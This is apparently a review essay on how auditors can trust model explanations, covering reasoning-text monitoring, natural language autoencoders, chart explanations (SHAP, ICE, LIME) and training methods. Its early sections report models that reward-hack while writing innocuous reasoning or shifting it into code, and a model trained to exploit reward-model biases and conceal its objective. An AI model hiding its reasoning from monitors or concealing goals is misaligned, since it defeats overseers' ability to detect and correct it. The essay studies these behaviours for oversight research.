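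An incomplete text can still help an auditor. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a reasoning text reflects the model's internal computation from whether a monitor can use the text to detect the behaviour of interest. In one case study, the prompt contained a hint from an authority. A monitor could tell which answers the hint had changed, even though seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In another, about security vulnerabilities, the researchers found internal states that influenced the output, but a monitor that could see the reference answer did no better than always giving the more common verdict. Auditors therefore need separate evidence that a text is faithful and that monitoring it will work.

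Readers may also trust a model's explanation because they assume the model has inside knowledge of its own reasons. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Would this change your answer?* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to predict how changes to a prompt would affect its own behaviour, and trained the other model on the same data. A model with inside knowledge should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, but neither did. Earlier experiments with hints gave mixed results.

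### Do the words have their usual meaning?

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use language effectively but by different rules from ours. In the sprint problem, for example, a reader would take "let me break this down step by step" as filler, but it changed what the model wrote next, while a sentence full of relevant facts did not. This evidence is indirect because the experiment measured which sentences depended on each other, not what any word meant to the model.

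Training can make a model's written explanation a worse guide to its actual reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* describes experiments in which researchers penalised models for writing bad reasoning. The models kept cheating but wrote harmless-looking reasoning. In another experiment, penalties for particular strings of text led a model to express the same reasoning in code. An auditor who relies on a reassuring text is therefore also assuming that the provider didn't train the model to sound reassuring.

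### Turning internal activity into sentences

Auditors could avoid relying on a model's account of itself if they could read its internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic for translating activations into English.

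A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short snippets that describe it. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the snippets and tries to recover the original activation. The two train together, and the verbalizer earns more reward the closer the reconstruction comes. The researchers measure success as

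1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h is the activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The NLAs that they evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this formula doesn't require the snippets to be readable or true. The snippets are in English because both copies first learn from summaries by another Claude model, which the researchers had asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at a certain point in a text. When they skipped this initial training, some NLAs produced garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

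There is good evidence that the reconstructor relies mainly on the ordinary meaning of the snippets, rather than on a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the snippets, shuffled them and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly each time. Rewording would have destroyed a message written in a private code. However, what the snippets say in ordinary English can still be false.

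### An audit for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective so that auditors could practise finding it. The model had learned about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and it exploited these errors. Anthropic had four teams of researchers investigate the model without knowing its objective. They used techniques such as searching the training data and examining the model's internals.

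Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a version of the model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. Further training had taught it to act on 47 of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. This time the auditor was an automated agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, the agent had to find out that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models.

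Anthropic's announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) won between 12% and 15% of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. In earlier work, success had depended on access to the training data. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found that the NLA's descriptions of the response mentioned known biases of reward models.

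This is an improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on a later layer, its descriptions often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor who assumed that a description covers everything important would have found the biases but missed their connection to reward models.

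A planted objective may also be unusually easy to spot. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in such tests, the descriptions mention something that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as reward models in a conversation about recipes. When a model misbehaves without a planted fault, something in the prompt is usually the cause, so a description that mentions it doesn't stand out.

### Does a good description have to be true?

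Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reconstruction test checks whether a description identifies an activation, not whether it explains what the activation does. Suppose an NLA describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part is meant to explain what the activation does. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, so a false explanation can score as well as a true one.

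The argument is conceptual and uses idealised examples, but an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports it. The experiment used a stand-in for the monitor to score the NLA's own descriptions of activations from 40 conversations against wrong descriptions. The scores reliably distinguished activations but barely detected false details. The NLA's description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. However, it scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four claims made false only 56% to 64% of the time, when chance would have given 50%.

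Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a single true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the difference was noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. Deleting a false claim on a related subject also hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim, which Šekrst and Geld take as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth.

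An auditor can catch some errors by reading the transcript. For example, one NLA description stated that a prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims and found that NLAs invent details at a substantial rate, which training did not reduce. Broad themes were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across several tokens. But these were all claims about the input. An auditor can't use the transcript to check a claim that the model suspects a test or wants to avoid detection, and nobody knows whether NLAs invent such claims more or less often than claims about the input.

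The researchers who developed NLAs advise auditors to read the descriptions for themes, treat them as hypotheses, and confirm them by other methods. They followed this advice in their own case studies. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. In another case, the descriptions suggested that the model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and fed the difference back into the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

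Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best where auditors need it least. Researchers could check the rhyme because they could watch it change, but nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding problems, NLA descriptions indicated such a belief for 26% of problems, compared with less than 1% of the ordinary conversations sampled. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts from 11 tests more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same for every test. Šekrst and Geld object that an internal state could produce the same results by registering only that prompts look artificial, without any belief about tests. The makers warn that the percentages are useful only for comparisons and don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test.

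### Can the descriptions explain behaviour?

Some of the strongest evidence for the critics comes from Karvonen and colleagues, whose team includes three of the NLA's makers. They collected surprising behaviour from ordinary models and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

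An automated agent then read the original transcripts and predicted whether specific edits would change the behaviour. Neither an NLA nor two other tools that read activations improved its predictions. The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but for edits that did change the behaviour, they explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The agent had to infer the cause from the two being mentioned near each other, much as a reader of an ICE curve might infer importance from a steep slope.

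Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLA descriptions help people form hypotheses. They found that Claude Opus could guess the cause in four of the published NLA case studies, including the Russian answer and the rhyme, from a description of the behaviour alone. But their experiments covered only behaviour whose cause someone could confirm by editing the prompt, and anyone who can do that doesn't need an NLA. The makers recommend NLAs for the harder cases, which remain untested.

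Other results show that the descriptions do contain information about the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). Three models received the same text, but the descriptions revealed a different word for each, which couldn't have happened if the NLAs had merely paraphrased the text.

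Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used NLAs to extract knowledge that the small model Qwen3-8B couldn't readily report. For example, they asked it to date a passage of prose. For almost every wording of the request, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the passage.

Their work also addresses the invented details, though it doesn't settle the philosophical objection. They added a short final stage of training in which a language model judged the claims, rewarding true ones and penalising false ones. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but it can't directly train the claims about processing, because the judge has nothing to check them against. When the researchers used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

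Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. On two other tests, performance got worse with further training even as the reconstructions improved, which is consistent with the idea that a better reconstruction isn't necessarily a better explanation.

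### Who has tested human readers?

Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports separate claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and mark the second kind as hypotheses until someone has altered the activation and checked the model's response. They also want each report to give the error rate for checkable claims. They intend these proposals to stop readers from mistaking fluency for accuracy, but don't test them on readers in the paper.

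There is still no measurement of how often a fluent description would lead a human auditor to the wrong verdict. In the experiments on NLAs, automated agents did the auditing and language models did most of the judging. A limited search found no 2026 study that scored people's verdicts after they had audited a model through its written reasoning or through NLA descriptions. The four teams in the 2025 exercise were human, but they worked before NLAs existed, and the participants in Levy and colleagues' study judged sentences rather than models.

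## Can readers be taught what an explanation does not show?

Labels like those Šekrst and Geld want on language-model reports help only if readers take notice of them. The best evidence that readers can learn an explanation's limits comes from research on charts. In the 2026 trial by Xuan and colleagues, people spent a few minutes with a chatbot that pointed out what they couldn't learn from a chart. They became much better at noticing questions they couldn't answer from the chart, though they still missed more than a third.

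### How the Explanation Navigator works

The chatbot in the earlier interviews found a suitable explanation for each question, but people kept their mistaken rules about the chart they had started with. Its successor, the Explanation Navigator, also takes that chart into account. It handles each question in four steps:

1. It works out what the user wants to know.
2. It checks whether the chart on the screen can answer that.
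3. If the chart can't, it explains why.
4. It then shows an explanation that can, and says why this one is suitable.

Suppose Dana is looking at her ICE curves and asks which feature matters most to her score. The Navigator would explain that each curve comes from varying one feature while the others stay fixed, so she can't use the curves to rank the features' contributions to her current score. It would then display a SHAP chart and leave the curves on the screen for comparison. If she had asked whether lower utilisation would raise her score, it would have answered from the utilisation curve.

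The Navigator runs on a language model, GPT-5.1, but takes its information about explanation methods from entries the researchers wrote, not from the model's own knowledge. Each entry covers a method's purpose, how it works and what readers can't conclude from it. Ordinary code computes the charts. The Navigator still chose an unsuitable tool for 17 of the 100 questions the researchers checked, out of 1,251 that participants asked the full system. The average participant asked about 12 questions, so she might have received two unsuitable replies. The researchers checked only the choice of tool, not whether the Navigator then described a chart's limits accurately.

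### Why correct information may not be enough

The third step comes from research on teaching. A student who holds a misconception can read the correct facts and keep the misconception, because nothing in the text makes her notice the conflict. A refutation text states the false belief, explains why it is false and gives the correct account. One might read, "Many people think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. In fact, the Earth is farthest from the Sun in July. The tilt of its axis causes the seasons." Across several dozen comparisons, students learned moderately more from refutation texts than from other materials.

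Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* (2024) describes an experiment in which students all read the same misinformation about dental health and a correct article, in either order. The article either gave only the facts or refuted the misinformation before giving them. All four groups learned something, but students who read the misinformation and then the plain facts did worst. Those who read a refutation had fewer misconceptions, whichever text they read first.

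The people in the interviews were in much the same position as the group that did worst, since they saw the right answers only after they had made up a false rule. But the students got their false belief from a text, while the interviewees invented theirs. A refutation has to name the belief the reader holds, and whoever makes a chart may not know what readers will invent. The Navigator avoids this problem because it responds only after the reader asks a question. A reader who asks which feature matters most while looking at an ICE curve may well believe that the curve shows this.

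### What the trial found

Xuan and colleagues randomly assigned 316 people to three conditions, with either SHAP charts or ICE curves. One group saw only the chart and a short note on what it shows. Another used a version of the Navigator that stopped after the third step, so it explained why a question couldn't be answered from the chart but didn't offer another explanation. The last group used the full Navigator. Everyone studied the charts of two sample applicants, and the people with a chatbot had to ask it several questions about each.

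The test then used two new applicants, and people no longer had the chatbot, so they had to rely on what they had learned. Each person answered ten questions, all of which included the option "cannot tell from this explanation". The chart contained the answers to four of them, and "cannot tell" was the correct answer to the other six.

| Condition | SHAP: questions the chart can't answer | ICE: questions the chart can't answer | SHAP: questions the chart can answer |
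|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% | 67.6% |
| Plus reasons why the chart can't answer | 49.7% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% | 80.4% |

People who saw only the chart and the note did no better than chance on the unanswerable SHAP questions, where random guessing would have scored about 28%. The note was accurate, but like a facts-only text, it described only what the chart showed. With the full Navigator, people made fewer than half as many of these mistakes for both kinds of chart.

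With the full Navigator, people improved on both unanswerable and answerable questions. On the answerable ones, they gained 12.8 percentage points for SHAP and 13.4 for ICE. Greater caution alone can't explain these results, because someone who answered "cannot tell" to everything would get all six unanswerable questions right but all four answerable ones wrong.

It is less clear whether disclosing the limits alone made some readers of ICE curves too cautious. They appear to have done about four points worse on the answerable questions than people with no chatbot, judging by the paper's figure for their accuracy over all ten questions. But some of the overall figures for SHAP don't match the separate ones. For example, people who saw only a SHAP chart and the note should have averaged about 44% based on the separate figures, but the paper reports 49.3%. One of these numbers must be wrong,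 so the apparent drop for ICE curves may also be an error.

### Which part of the lesson worked?

The two chatbots provide the cleanest comparison, because both groups had the same instructions and spent a similar time chatting (6.4 and 7.4 minutes on average). The full Navigator's users recognised 16 percentage points more of the unanswerable SHAP questions and 26.3 more of the ICE ones than the other chatbot's users. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing a chart that can answer a question helps people understand why the original can't. People may also find it easier to remember that another chart answers a question than that this one doesn't.

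The comparison with people who had no chatbot is less fair. Only the chatbot groups had the explicit goal of finding out what the chart could and couldn't show, and they spent five or six minutes longer on the study. Some of their advantage may come from the goal or the extra time rather than the chatbot, and the researchers could have given both to everyone.

The trial also had no group whose chatbot offered a better explanation without mentioning the limits of the first. Xuan and colleagues left this group out because that approach had failed in the interviews. But the nine interviewees had already committed to their answers, and a second chart might do much more for people who haven't. So the trial shows that disclosing the limits works better when the chatbot also offers another explanation, but not whether the disclosure improves on offering that explanation alone.

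A bigger doubt is how far the lesson carries over to other mistakes. The researchers put the misreadings from the interviews into the Navigator's entries, and most test questions were of the same kinds as those in the interviews. The instructions for the chatbot groups suggested asking whether a better on-time payment rate would raise the applicant's score, which resembles one of the test questions. The trial therefore shows that people can learn limits identified in advance, but not that they become more likely to notice a limit nobody has mentioned.

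Auditors will meet many such limits. The Navigator's entry for SHAP charts explains that the chart compares the applicant with an average one, applies only to her and doesn't predict what would happen if she changed something, but the entry doesn't mention correlated features. Someone who learned the whole entry could still overlook a postcode that stands in for income, or fail to ask whether the lender's chart was honest.

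### Can a written document do the same job?

A document is easier to produce than a chatbot and can cover far more limits. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes that every explanation method come with a standard description. Its template has 36 entries in five groups: what the method can be applied to, how people use it, how understandable its output is, what security and privacy risks it creates, and how it has been validated. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for anyone who reports feature attributions. A fact sheet mainly describes the method itself, while the checklist also covers the choices behind a particular set of results, such as the reference data and the number of samples.

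Both ask for information about the assumptions behind the chart in which an applicant's bar for age has zero length.

| What the auditor assumes | Relevant entry in a fact sheet | Relevant item in the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| A bar of zero means the model doesn't use age | Caveats and assumptions | The reference data, and how the method treats missing features |
| The model treats other applicants the same way | Whether the explanation covers one case, a group or the whole model | Whether the attribution is for one case or an average |
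| No other feature stands in for age | The effect of correlated features | Known failure modes that apply to this case |
| The explanation comes from the model in use | Which model and data the explanation draws on | Which model the attribution describes |

Completing these entries could help the person who does it. Sokol and Flach compare fact sheets to the checklists that keep even experienced surgical teams from making simple oversights when they account for their instruments. They argue that a list like theirs could have prevented some of LIME's problems, such as giving different explanations for the same case. But an auditor, unlike a surgical team using its own checklist, has to understand entries that somebody else has written.

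Sarpong and Commey's worked example shows how hard it could be to teach readers an explanation's limits. For a credit-risk model with 14 features, they state in the item on reference data that the SHAP values use 1,000 samples from the training data. An auditor who knows the mathematics can infer from this what a bar of zero means, but one who doesn't will probably keep her mistaken assumption. In the item on failure modes, they warn more directly that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71), so the chart understates their joint effect.

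Most of these entries are closer to plain statements of fact than to refutations. A refutation for the age chart might read: "You may think a bar of zero means the model ignores age. It doesn't mean that. The bar compares this applicant with the average, so it can be zero because her age is typical. A better first check is to compare the bars of older and younger applicants." Nobody seems to have tested whether notes like this work better than an ordinary fact sheet.

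Writers of such documents may also share their readers' misconceptions. According to Sarpong and Commey, published papers have claimed that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. A researcher who believes this wouldn't think to warn readers about it. The checklist partly addresses this problem because it refers authors to a table of known failures that includes reading attributions as causes.

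Neither document is much protection against a provider who wants to mislead. Providers can fill in both themselves. Sokol and Flach call their template a fact sheet rather than a standard, and let people complete as much of it as they like, because they worry that compulsory standards would slow research and put people off. That may be sensible for researchers developing a method, but in an audit it would let a lender leave the most important entry blank. Sarpong and Commey's checklist is also a proposal that no one has to follow.

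Neither paper reports a test of whether readers consult these documents, understand them or reach better conclusions with them. Sokol and Flach recommend user studies for explanation methods, and a fact sheet would need the same kind of test.

Sokol also worked on the Navigator, which gives users less information at once. Xuan and colleagues argue that a full list of a method's assumptions leaves users to work out which ones matter to their question. The Navigator's entries are in effect very short fact sheets, and a language model picks out the relevant part when a user needs it. An auditor might use the Navigator to avoid a mistake while reading a chart, and the full written fact sheet to check or defend her verdict later.

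### Tutorials and general training

Participants took the Navigator's test without the chatbot, so the trial is also evidence that a few minutes of training can work, at least briefly. There is less evidence for ordinary tutorials, although researchers have long seen the need for them. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, notes that some studies found explanations during a task were not enough for people to fully understand the AI, so researchers turned to tutorials beforehand. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had a printed tutorial and still misread their charts.

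Training can also affect different people in opposite ways. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people did two batches of tasks with help from an AI, and some had a tutorial in between. The tutorial benefited those who had overestimated their own performance at the start but harmed those who had underestimated it. It made no significant difference to those who had judged themselves accurately, or to participants on average. The study measured how well people did the tasks and whether they relied on the AI appropriately, not how they read explanations. Still, it suggests that a course on the limits of explanations might make an overconfident auditor more careful but lead an already cautious one to reject sound evidence. The average improvement in the Navigator trial doesn't rule this out, because Xuan and colleagues didn't report results separately for confident and cautious people.

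Some training corrects readers' assumptions about the world instead of the chart. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) studied words that a model treats as surprising evidence that a text is positive or negative. Happy customers write "no problems so far", so a model may count "problems" in favour of a review, but a reader who doesn't think of that phrase might dismiss this as a mistake. Without help, people were right only 25% of the time about whether the model should treat such a word as strong evidence, no better than guessing. All but one of the added displays made them significantly more accurate. Concrete explanations also helped them think of situations in which the word would be informative.

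This kind of help addresses the mistake of reporting "Chicago" as a fault in the detector of fake hotel reviews. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) explores tutorials that use the model itself to teach people about such patterns. But an auditor also needs to learn when a surprising feature is a fault. A tutorial that always supplies a good reason for the model's behaviour could teach her to excuse a shortcut like the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

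General education about AI might also help people read explanations, but this is uncertain. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), human-resources managers rated the interface of a recruiting tool with and without explanations. The explanations significantly improved the ratings only among managers with at least moderate AI literacy. Managers with low literacy also gave higher ratings with explanations, by 0.2 to 0.3 points, but these differences could have been due to chance. The study measured literacy rather than teaching it, so the more literate managers may have differed in other ways too.

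Ratings are also a poor guide to understanding, because a manager may like an interface more either when she understands the explanation or when she mistakenly thinks she does. In the 2023 study of 200 online workers, people who knew more about machine learning were no better at noticing what an explanation left out. If that holds for auditors, they may need a general course on AI less than lessons on the particular charts they use.

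### From recognising limits to better audits

Even with the full Navigator, people still made many errors. Suppose an auditor's verdict depends on three conclusions that a SHAP chart doesn't support, and she has a 65.7% chance of noticing each problem. If these chances are independent, she'll notice all three only 28% of the time. That is still much better than the 2% chance she would have at the rate for people without the chatbot. Both figures are probably somewhat low, since someone who notices one problem is more likely to notice the next.

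The trial didn't test auditors, though. Most participants were lay people, and 71% reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. They took the lesson and the test in a single session of about 15 minutes. There was no follow-up test, so we can't tell whether they would remember the limits a week later, or when they next had to assess a model. Experts might learn faster because they know how the methods work, or more slowly because they have used the same mistaken rule for years.

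Disclosure may also make explanations less attractive. People who learned only about the limits of a SHAP chart rated it as significantly less detailed than people without a chatbot did. With the full Navigator, the rating recovered. ICE curves showed no such effect, and neither chatbot significantly changed how easy people found the charts to understand. An auditor benefits from seeing that a chart lacks detail, because the chart does leave out what she needs. But a company that judges its explanations by customer satisfaction would have a reason not to disclose their limits, or at least to offer something else along with the disclosure.

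The researchers also measured how people answered questions about a chart, not how well they judged a model. An auditor who says "I can't tell" will do better only if she then looks for other evidence. If she has no time or no access to the model, she may approve it anyway. To test whether the training improves audits, researchers could give it to half of a group of auditors and check whether that half catches more planted faults than the other half without rejecting more sound models.

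Teaching readers the limits of an explanation also requires someone to know those limits. Researchers can derive many of the limits of SHAP and ICE from the methods' definitions, which is how Xuan and colleagues could write reliable entries for their chatbot. They couldn't write an equally definite entry for a language model's written reasoning, which mentions some influences on the model's answer much more often than others.

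## Can models and audit procedures be designed so that the needed assumptions hold or are tested?

An auditor who reads a LIME chart assumes that a straight line describes how the model treats applicants similar to the one being explained. The lender can train a model for which this is true, instead of teaching her to doubt it. Lenders can also design the model to rule out some surprising behaviour, or use one short enough to print. If the lender has done none of this, the auditor can still test her assumptions before relying on them.

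### Training the model to suit the explanation

A LIME line misleads when the model bends too sharply for any line to follow. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, therefore change the model. Ordinary training looks for the model f with the smallest average error on the training cases. Their method adds a penalty and minimises

(1/N) Σ [ L(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) + γ R(f, xᵢ) ],

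where L is the error on case i and γ sets how much the penalty R counts. To compute R, the software samples m points x′ⱼ around the case, collects the model's predictions for them, fits a linear model g to those predictions and averages the squared misses:

R(f, x) = (1/m) Σ ( f(x′ⱼ) − g(x′ⱼ) )².

The penalty is zero for a linear model, however steep it is. Ben's low income, for example, leaves him with scores of 10, 40 and 0 at utilisations of 0%, 20% and 80%. If the sample covers all three values equally, the best-fitting line passes through 25, 20 and 5, missing his scores by 15, 20 and 5 points. The penalty, which is the mean squared error, is then about 217, and training would tend to flatten the hump. If the sample covers only 0% and 20%, a line fits perfectly and the penalty is zero. The method makes the auditor's assumption roughly true over a distance that the developer chose, so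 the auditor needs to know that distance.

Plumb and colleagues tried the penalty on seven regression datasets and one about hospital deaths. They report that it improved the fit of the explanations by at least 25%, and often by more than half, though some of their results with a second explanation method show gains closer to 20%. The models' predictions improved slightly on three datasets and stayed about as accurate on the others. For one case in a dataset of house prices, a version of the penalty that takes less computation cut the error of LIME's linear explanation from 1.15 to 0.02 and the number of features in it from 11 to 7.

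In a user study, 54 online workers had to move a predicted house price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. They needed 8.00 steps on average with the penalised model, compared with 11.45 with the ordinary one. More of them found the penalised model's explanations useful (28, compared with 11 who preferred the ordinary model's). But these workers saw the new price after every step, so they soon found out when an explanation was wrong, while an auditor reading a file of charts gets no such feedback.

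The penalty acts only around training cases. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) give a bound for everyone else. If the error in any neighbourhood is at most C, then with probability 1 − δ the average error over the population is at most

(average over n cases) + C √( log(1/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 cases and a δ of 5%, the added term is about 1.2% of C. The proof assumes that the n errors are independent, so an auditor should measure them on new cases rather than those used to develop the model. The bound also applies only to the average error, which could be low even if the explanations were useless for a minority of 1%.

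Even for a single applicant, a good average fit may not be enough. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows that an explanation can fit well across a neighbourhood but be wrong in the part that the explanation singles out, which is where the user applies it. A good fit to the model also supports conclusions only about the model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple linear models to imitate neural networks. Some matched the network closely but predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

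Some networks produce their own explanation by choosing new linear weights for each case, but these weights can misrepresent how the model uses its inputs. Suppose the true rule is 2a + 3b, and an applicant has a = b = 1. Weights of 2 and 3 give the right score of 5, but so do weights of 5 and 0, which would lead an auditor to think the model ignores b. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) warns of degenerate solutions like this. It proposes requiring the weights chosen for one case to also predict the model's output for nearby cases, a remedy similar to Plumb's.

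### Ruling out reversals

A monotonic constraint forces a model's score to move in only one direction as a feature rises and the others stay fixed. If a lender constrains the on-time payment rate, paying more bills on time can never lower anyone's score. One of the most common assumptions about counterfactuals, that going further in the same direction does no harm, is then safe. People also often misread a negative SHAP bar as meaning that a change in the favourable direction would raise the score. In a model that adds up points, that reading is correct for a constrained feature if the change is large enough.

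The monotonicity constraint doesn't help when features interact. In the bank's second model, Carla had a bar of −4.2 for utilisation although changing her utilisation could not affect her, and she would have the same bar if the model were monotonic. The constraint also doesn't help with a bar of zero, which may mean only that the applicant is typical.

To check a constraint without trusting the lender, an auditor can raise only the payment rate for a few thousand random applicants and see whether any score falls.

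*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) measured how much performance models that predict loan defaults lose under monotonicity constraints, using five public datasets and three software libraries. On the two large datasets, with about 150,000 and a million loans, the constraints typically lowered AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones) by less than 0.2%. Their effect on calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual default rates) varied more, which matters to lenders who set interest rates from those probabilities.

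How much harm the constraints did depended mainly on whether they suited the data. Suppose our bank decides that more utilisation must never raise a score. Its model gives 10 points at 0% and 40 at 20%, so the closest permitted curve gives 25 at both. Applicants with 20% utilisation were the only low-income applicants who used to get loans, and their drop from 40 points to 25 puts them below the threshold. The charts are now easier to read correctly, but the bank refuses everyone with a low income and approves everyone else.

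### Models short enough to read

Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, recommend models that people can inspect directly for any decision that could change someone's life. These include linear models, decision trees, rule lists and monotonically constrained models. One reason they give is that people need to be able to appeal such decisions. They mention Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State in 2016, who had to contest a decision without knowing how the model had reached it.

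People also misread transparent models. In the 2023 study with lay readers, those who saw the whole model noticed only about a quarter of the questions it left open. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, cite research in which a linear model's formula confused people and a decision tree's diagram led them to pick the feature at the top as the most important.

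Suppose a decision tree first splits applicants by whether they are over 60. It then approves those over 60 if their utilisation is below 50%, and everyone else if theirs is below 55%. A reader who judges importance by position in the tree would name age as the main factor, but age changes the decision only when utilisation is between 50% and 55%.

This objection is weaker for audits, because an auditor who wants to know whether the tree uses age can see that it does and work out exactly whom this affects. She needs no assumption about a baseline, about how other applicants compare with this one, or about what an explanation method left out. She still has to assume that the lender really uses the printed tree and that none of its features stands in for a forbidden one. A transparent model therefore lets a careful reader correct a mistake, which a single SHAP chart often doesn't, but it does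 little for a reader who never doubts her first impression. It automatically passes the first of two tests that Sokol and Vogt argue should be kept separate: whether an explanation is true to the model, and whether people understand the way it is presented.

### When the heat maps look right

Developers can also train a model on its explanations. In explanation-guided learning, someone marks the part of each training picture that ought to matter, and training minimises

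prediction error + λ × explanation error,

where the explanation error measures how far the model's heat map strays from the marked part. An auditor would find the resulting maps reassuring. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether such a model has changed its behaviour or only its maps.

The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. They planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that tended to appear with a certain garment, or a tint over the whole picture. At its strongest, the shortcut matched the garment 95% of the time. They then compared two ways of using the marked areas. Some training methods acted on the heat map, by penalising importance outside the garment or rewarding a match with its outline. Others changed the pictures, for example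 by showing the network the garment alone.

The methods that acted on the heat map increased the share of importance that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but when the shortcut stopped being informative, these networks were at most 1.6 points more accurate than networks without the extra training. The methods that acted on the pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less.

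Dembinsky and colleagues also measured how much each network relied on the garment rather than the shortcut. They took its accuracy on pictures with only the garment and subtracted its accuracy on pictures with only the shortcut. Training on the garment alone raised this difference most reliably, at least for the corner square and for strongly matched backgrounds. It did little to reduce reliance on the tint, because a tinted garment keeps its tint when it is cut out of the picture.

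With the strongest background shortcut, training on the garment alone made the network more accurate and less dependent on the background, but all six explanation methods became less faithful by a standard measure. Before such training, a map that highlights the corner square may be faithful, since the network does use the square. A developer who trains the map to highlight the garment instead can destroy the evidence an auditor would have needed.

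The pictures were artificial, and the team chose each method's strength using the same test set on which it reports accuracy. This probably exaggerates the accuracy gains, including the already small ones from correcting heat maps. The maps improved most clearly for explanation methods closely related to the one used in training, and less for LIME and SHAP. An auditor might therefore learn more from a method that the developer didn't train against, but she would learn most from repeating the test with the garment and the shortcut shown separately.

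### Turning a claim into a test

That test works because the claim "the model looks at the garment" is stated as a prediction that could prove false. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same principle to language models, counting a written explanation as faithful if an observer who has read it can better predict the model's answers to related questions. An auditor can do the same with any explanation by writing her claim as a prediction about outputs, listing the assumptions that led her to it, and testing each one.

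Changing inputs is the most direct test. DeGrave and colleagues used it when they swapped the markers on X-rays. A second test is to apply the same explanation method to a model that has learned nothing. Sarpong and Commey describe creating such a model by replacing the original's weights with random numbers or retraining it on shuffled labels. If the explanation hardly changes, it doesn't reflect what the model learned. Two heat-map methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the test with random weights. Sarpong and Commey stress that passing proves little, since a method can respond to training and still be useless for the auditor's purpose.

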